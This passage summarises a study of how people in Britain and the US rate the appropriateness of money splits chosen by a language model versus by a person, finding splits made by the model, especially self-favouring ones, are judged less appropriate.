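People may also judge an assistant by a different standard from the one they apply to a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with Krupka and Weber's method. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how appropriate each way of dividing £10 between two people was, in whole pounds. Half rated splits chosen by one of the two people, and the rest rated splits chosen by a language model to which that person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate. But people rated 8 of the 11 splits,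 including the even one, as less appropriate when the model chose them, and the drop was larger for splits that favoured the person who had delegated the decision.

In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, one side proposed how to split some money and the other could reject the offer, which left both with nothing. People considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on somebody's behalf as for a person to do so, so the objection wasn't to models making decisions about money in general. People seem to mind more when a model decides how to divide the money. An assistant that divides a restaurant bill in its user's favour may therefore annoy the other guests more than the user would have by doing the same thing.
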